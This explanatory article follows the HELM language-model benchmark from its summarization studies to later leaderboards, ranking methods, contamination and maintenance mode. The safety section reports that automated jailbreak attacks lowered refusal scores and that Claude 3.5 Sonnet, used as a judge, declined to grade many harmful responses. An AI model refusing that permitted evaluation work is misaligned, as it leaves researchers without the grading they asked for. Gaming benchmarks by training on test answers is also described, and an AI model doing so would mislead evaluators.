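Beating a poor reference doesn't show that a model writes as well as a person. For a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers through Upwork and paid them $4 per summary, each of which took about 12 to 15 minutes. Three writers summarized each article, and there were 50 articles from each dataset. They aimed for about 50 words, as if writing for a newsletter. Because length can sway raters, the researchers adjusted text-davinci-002's prompt so that its summaries matched the writers' average length.

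Crowd workers rated the writers' summaries and the model's about equally. They judged 93% of the writers' summaries faithful and 98% of the model's. The writers' summaries scored slightly higher on coherence (4.39 to 4.26) and slightly lower on relevance (4.26 to 4.40).

The model copied much longer passages than the writers did, giving its summaries a density of 12.1, compared with 2.07 for the writers' summaries. In ten pairs that the researchers read closely, the model sometimes copied a whole sentence, which the writers never did.

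Six people hired through Upwork, one of whom had also written summaries for the study, then compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which was the model's. Overall they chose the model's and the writers' summaries equally often, but they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.32 when they were asked which summary contained more facts. Some raters consistently preferred the model's summaries and others the writers', and these preferences cancelled out in the average. The rater who had also been a writer copied little in their own summaries but chose the model's 57% of the time.

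The tie therefore partly reflects the raters' taste, and a different panel could have produced a different result. Rating more articles would not fix this. According to *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024), a preference between news summarizers usually emerges within about 50 examples, so 100 is a reasonable number. Experts disagree too. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), experts who compared summaries of similar quality had an average agreement of only 0.044. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) warns that raters may bring general preferences unrelated to the article, and recommends asking them a more precise question.

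The result also depends on who wrote the human summaries. In *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3's news summaries beat the datasets' references, but raters put them below new human summaries written to cover the key elements of each story. Zhang and colleagues' findings can fairly be read as showing that the model does as well as a freelancer with fifteen minutes, but their evidence doesn't cover the best summaries people can write.

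### Newer models and other kinds of document

HELM and its follow-up tested only short news articles in English. *References Matter* extended the comparison to 48 documents in 12 genres, with three master's students as raters. The models again scored about the same as people or slightly higher. Claude 3.5 averaged 4.26 for relevance and 4.75 for coherence, compared with 4.22 and 4.54 for the human summaries. When choosing the best of nine summaries, the raters picked Claude's 17% of the time and a given human summary 9% of the time.

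*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with harder documents. It tested five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded research talks and European Union laws. Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence.

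Like Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues commissioned new human summaries, 120 in all, and the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five kinds of document. Liu's writers had up to two hours for each document. The extra time and the harder material could both help explain why human summaries rated higher than the models' here but only about the same in the earlier study. None of the five datasets consists of single news articles, so the newer result limits how widely the earlier one applies but does not overturn it.

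Liu and colleagues' raters agreed far more closely than Zhang and colleagues' did, with agreement of 0.70 or above on every quality. This is partly because of how the raters were selected. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test of how well their scores matched an expert's, and the researchers later excluded raters whose scores drifted from the rest. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it also screens out people with different tastes, whose disagreement was one of the main findings of the earlier study.

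The study also raises the question of whether a "faithful" summary can include true information that its source lacks. When Liu and colleagues checked summaries of scientific papers against the papers alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average. Their scores rose when the check also drew on outside sources, because much of what the writers had added was true background. XSUM's references may score low for the same reason, since a detail from the missing first sentence can be true and still count as unfaithful.

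Language models acting as judges also preferred the human summary, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. This is striking because *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that such judges usually prefer machine-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two share few words.

Studies disagree about the quality of human reference summaries of conversations. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) found that references edited by people covered the essential content of dialogues better than any model's summary. But *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) reports that the human references in its datasets did worse in a fact-by-fact check than even the weakest small model. The references for meetings and media interviews were especially poor and left out much of the key information. The healthcare references were considerably more complete, which the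 study attributes to expert writers and rules designed for the field.

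## How HELM was used and criticised after 2022

After 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) turned HELM into a software framework and built a series of smaller benchmarks on it. Its later general-purpose benchmarks kept few of the original seven metrics and left out news summarization, the task Durmus had worked on. In June 2026, CRFM stopped adding results to the leaderboards.

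### Later versions

The team now calls the 2022 benchmark HELM Classic. In December 2023 it introduced a lighter version, which Liang, Mai and colleagues describe in *HELM Lite* (2023) as testing only capabilities. They dropped calibration because many newer models no longer gave users the probabilities behind their answers. They also removed the altered questions used to test robustness and fairness, because those scores had closely followed accuracy, and information retrieval, because it was expensive to run. They added medicine, law and translation, and planned to cover safety in a separate benchmark.

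The correlation with accuracy is a weak reason to drop robustness and fairness, because a benchmark without altered questions would miss exceptions such as OPT's uneven handling of comments that mention Black and White people.

These are the main later leaderboards for text models:

| Leaderboard | What it tests | How it scores models | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite (December 2023) | Question answering, mathematics, law, medicine, translation | Accuracy | None |
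| Safety (November 2024) | Social bias, and responses to harmful or harmless requests | Accuracy on the bias test, grades from other models on the rest | None |
| Capabilities (March 2025) | Knowledge, reasoning, instructions, dialogue, mathematics | Accuracy and grades from other models | No separate test |
| Long Context (September 2025) | Finding and using information in very long texts | Accuracy and text overlap | Plots of novels |

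Liang, Mai and colleagues gave no specific reason for leaving summarization out of HELM Lite, but they noted that long answers are hard to score automatically, and most of Lite's tasks have short ones.

Capabilities still includes a little summarization. One of its example tasks is to summarize a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, without commas and with three highlighted sections. A script checks whether the model followed such instructions, so a summary full of false claims could still pass.

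HELM Long Context brought summarization back but scored it with ROUGE-L. In results that Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about novels correctly but scored only 0.174 out of 1 for summarizing them. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the top summarization score, 0.176, but came eighth of 11 models overall. Even human summaries score poorly against each other on ROUGE-L, so these scores are weak evidence of how good the summaries were.

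The framework also spread beyond general text models. The project's main documentation page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists HEIM for image generators, VHELM for models that process both images and text, MedHELM for medical tasks, and a version for audio. A copy of the project description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, names Capabilities, Safety and VHELM as the flagship leaderboards.

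### The project in late 2026

When HELM launched, Stanford CRFM wrote in *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) that it intended HELM to be a map of language models "continually updated over time". The continual updates ended on June 1, 2026, when HELM entered what its developers call maintenance mode. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers fix significant bugs when they have time. They still accept code for widely used models and tests, but they add no new features to the software and no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

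The old results remain online and anyone can still run the software, but many tests depend on companies' paid interfaces, which the maintainers warn may change or disappear. The leaderboards cover only models released up to mid-2026.

### Who used HELM

Many papers cite HELM as an example of a broad benchmark. Fewer use its software or results, but some research projects clearly do. A team at IBM analysed HELM's scores for 37 models to study how reliable benchmarks are. Researchers at Stanford used answers from 183 models to more than 78,000 questions to develop a more efficient way of testing models. Both projects depended on HELM's detailed published results, and HELM's developers added both methods to its software.

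OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies gave the Lite team free credits to run their models. The luxury-goods group LVMH collaborated on the Long Context leaderboard, and the developer Arabic.AI collaborated on the Arabic one. In December 2025, Arabic.AI's own model ranked first on the Arabic leaderboard, with the highest score on six of the seven tests. Outsiders can inspect every prompt and answer, which makes scoring errors difficult to hide, but a partner can still benefit from the choice of tests and settings. For instance, the Arabic leaderboard excluded models whose step-by-step "thinking" mode could not be switched off, which may have removed some strong competitors.

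The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, used HELM Safety to compare AI companies. Average scores ranged from 0.84 for xAI's Grok-4 to 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Two of the eight companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, had no score because HELM had not tested the models in question.

There is less evidence that governments used HELM. Stanford HAI's *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* (2023) presented HELM, which by then covered 34 models, to policymakers as a form of public reporting on AI. Three of the brief's four authors had worked on HELM, so the brief shows that they wanted policymakers to use the benchmark, but not that any did. The clearest link to standard-setting is the Lite team's work on safety tests with MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks.

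### One prompt for every model

Liang and colleagues themselves reported how much HELM's results depended on the format of its prompts. On HellaSwag, OPT (175B) scored 79.1% when each of the four possible endings appeared in a separate prompt. When all four appeared together and the model had to name one, it scored 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The format can also change how models compare. On OpenBookQA, OPT and Anthropic's model were within 3 points of each other under one format and almost 40 points apart under another.

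Letting developers choose their own prompts instead of using a single format also causes problems. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) points out that developers had reported scores on MMLU, a popular exam-style test, using non-standard prompting, which made the scores hard to compare. Its example is a Google blog post about Gemini Ultra. HELM publishes its prompts and the models' answers, so readers can at least see how each score was produced.

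The problem grew as chatbots replaced models that only continued a text. Chatbots often surrounded a correct answer with extra words, and the scoring program then marked the answer wrong. For Lite, the team added a general instruction to follow the format of the worked examples, but it did not tailor prompts to individual models. GPT-4 Turbo still ranked below the older GPT-4, which Liang, Mai and colleagues attributed to GPT-4 Turbo following instructions less well. They defended the strict scoring, arguing that other software often needs an answer in an exact format. That is reasonable for developers of such software, but less so for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

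The HELM Capabilities team found that models gave the same multiple-choice answer in many formats, such as in bold type or with an explanation after the letter, and rewrote the answer-extraction program to accept them. The team also used the prompts that each test's creators had published, where these existed. These changes reduced scoring errors but did not settle which prompt is fair, because every model still received the same one.

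### Rankings by win rate

HELM Classic and Lite combined scores from different tests into a mean win rate. For each scenario, this is the share of the other models that a model beats, and the final figure is the average over all scenarios:

Mean win rate = average over scenarios of (models beaten / other models compared)

Scores in different units can go into one ranking, but a model's result then depends on which others are in the comparison. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) illustrate this dependence in the IBM study, *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, with models like A, B and C below. Model D extends their example.

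| Model | Scores on three scenarios | Win rate: A and B | Win rate: A, B and C | Win rate: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| B | 12, 12, 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | – | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| D | 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | – | – | 0.44 |

With only models A and B, B wins on two of the three scenarios and ranks first. Adding C produces a tie, because A beats C on every scenario while B loses to C on the third. Adding D, which A also beats on every scenario, puts A first, although the scores of A and B have not changed.

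In HELM, the top two models, text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere's medium-sized model. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, because companies often release several sizes of a model with similar strengths. A company could exploit this by submitting slightly worse copies of its own model.

Perlitz and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depended on HELM's choice of scenarios. They repeatedly drew 16 scenarios at random from the original 16, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Neighbouring models at the top changed places about 22% of the time. They concluded that "discussing the top model is pointless" in HELM as it then stood.

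This test assumes that other sets of scenarios would have been equally valid. HELM's designers chose theirs to cover a range of uses, so a randomly drawn set is not quite a fair substitute. Even so, a reader with other uses in mind has little reason to trust a model's narrow lead.

Liang, Mai and colleagues acknowledged that win rates depend on the models compared, but they kept the method for Lite because they thought averaging different kinds of score was "dubious semantically". In March 2025, CRFM switched to a simple average for Capabilities, saying that win rates depend on the other models and that tiny differences in score can reverse a ranking. In the example above, B would average 10.7 and A 10, whatever other models were present. But the new average mixes accuracy with grades given by other models, which the team had originally wanted to avoid. The separate scores are more informative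 than either overall ranking.

### The cost of testing

Perlitz and colleagues estimated that evaluating a single model on a benchmark the size of HELM's 2022 evaluation costs more than $10,000 or takes more than 4,000 GPU hours. They found that using a tenth of the questions in each scenario produced almost the same ranking, and that even a 400-fold reduction sorted models into roughly the right groups.

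Flash-HELM, their version that needs less computation, first tests a model on a sample of 20 examples. If the model ranks far down, testing stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set, so most of the computation goes into ranking the best models. On seven models that the researchers had not used in designing the method, Flash-HELM gave rankings close to HELM's with up to 200 times less computation.

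Removing whole scenarios was a much worse way to save money, because the ranking depended heavily on which ones remained. This is a problem for HELM Capabilities, which has only five scenarios. Its designers chose each one to test a different named ability, so the individual scores are still useful, but the overall ranking depends on a very small selection.

A later method saves money by choosing questions to suit each model, as some school exams do. It uses the Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing:

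Probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher. Questions that are very easy or very hard for the model therefore provide little information about its ability, so the program picks questions whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability. In a trial reported by Stanford CRFM in 2025, this method estimated the ability of Llama 3.1 8B more accurately than random selection did over the first 200 questions. The trial covered one model on one dataset, although the team had checked the underlying difficulty estimates on 22 datasets.

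### Test questions in the training data

HELM publishes its test questions so that others can check its results, but developers can also train on them, either deliberately or because their programs collected the questions from the web. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) showed how far this could distort a leaderboard by training small, outdated models with fewer than 250 million parameters directly on HELM Lite's test sets.

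One of these, a version of BART with 69 million parameters, was trained on the answers to nine of Lite's ten tests. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, where the leaderboard's best score was 80.9%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On translation it scored 73.8, compared with 26.2 for the best real competitor. On OpenBookQA, the test left out of its training, it scored zero, compared with 97.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

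The model had memorized answers without learning the task. Its score of zero is lower than guessing would produce on a multiple-choice test, which suggests that it could not even give its answer in the right form.

Hasan and colleagues describe this experiment as a worst case. It shows that cheating would work on HELM Lite, but not that any company on the leaderboard cheated, or how much accidental leakage raised real scores. They recommend adding private or regularly changing tests to public ones. Outsiders could then no longer check all the questions, and being open to such checks was one of HELM's main strengths.

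HELM's later versions reduced the risk without removing it. The Capabilities team considered a test's age when choosing it, since newer questions have had less time to spread. For the novels in Long Context, the original test's creators had replaced the main characters' names. In one example, Virginia Woolf's Mrs Ramsay becomes Mrs Bronwyn, but the famous opening of *To the Lighthouse* is otherwise unchanged. A model that had memorized the book could probably still recognize it.

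### Whether the scores measure what they name

The safety leaderboard is the clearest example of this problem. It includes HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue page that reuses HELM's results, the original test disguises the requests with 16 attack methods, while HELM asks for the harmful material directly. A high HarmBench score in HELM therefore shows that a model refuses plain requests, but doesn't show whether it can resist determined attempts to get round its safeguards.

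*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) also tested nine models on a version with automated attacks, in which a program adds text designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Scores fell by about 26% on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 0.633 to 0.281, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.981 to 0.879.

HELM also changed other safety tests. As Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* notes, it draws a fixed set of prompts from old transcripts of people trying to provoke harmful answers. In the original exercise, people could adapt their attacks to the model's replies. A newer model may handle the old attacks easily and still fail against a person who adapts to its replies.

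Several of the tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate leading models. Stanford AIMS labels SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and the red-team test as saturated. In the Future of Life Institute comparison, every model scored at least 0.92 on the four tests other than HarmBench. Without HarmBench, the gap between the average scores of GPT-5 and Grok-4 shrinks from 0.14 to less than 0.04. The comparison of companies therefore largely reflects how their models answer direct harmful requests.

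Language models also do most of the grading. Kaiyom and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, although both were among the 24 models being tested. They had considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in one trial it graded only 72.8% of the responses, often refusing because the material was harmful. Using two judges reduces the effect of one model's preferences but does not correct errors they share.

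Kaiyom and colleagues acknowledged many of these limits. They warned that HELM Safety cannot certify a model as safe and that even the best performers are "very likely to display unsafe behaviors". Its low scores are more informative than its high ones, since a model that fails an obvious test has a definite problem.

### Durmus's later research

After HELM, Durmus continued to work on evaluation, but focused less on summaries and more on people's opinions and the social effects of AI. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compares language models' answers to US opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. It found mismatches comparable to the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Its clearest connection to HELM is that five of its six authors, Shibani Santurkar, Durmus, Ladhak, Liang and Hashimoto, had worked on the benchmark. It also resembles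 HELM in giving several models the same questions and measuring something other than correctness.

At Anthropic, she led *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), a study that extended the subject to other countries. It compared a model's answers with international survey results and found them closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Durmus is the only one of its 18 authors who also worked on HELM. The study's similarity to HELM is looser because it examines one model in depth instead of ranking many, but both assess more than whether a model's answers are correct.

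*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023) addresses how people and models work together, a gap HELM's developers had acknowledged at launch. Its authors include Durmus and five other members of the HELM team, among them Liang, Bommasani and Ladhak.

Durmus says on her website that her current work includes "policy-relevant evaluations" of election integrity, persuasion, political bias and misinformation. She lists the follow-up study of news summarization among her selected publications, but does not list HELM or comment on it.
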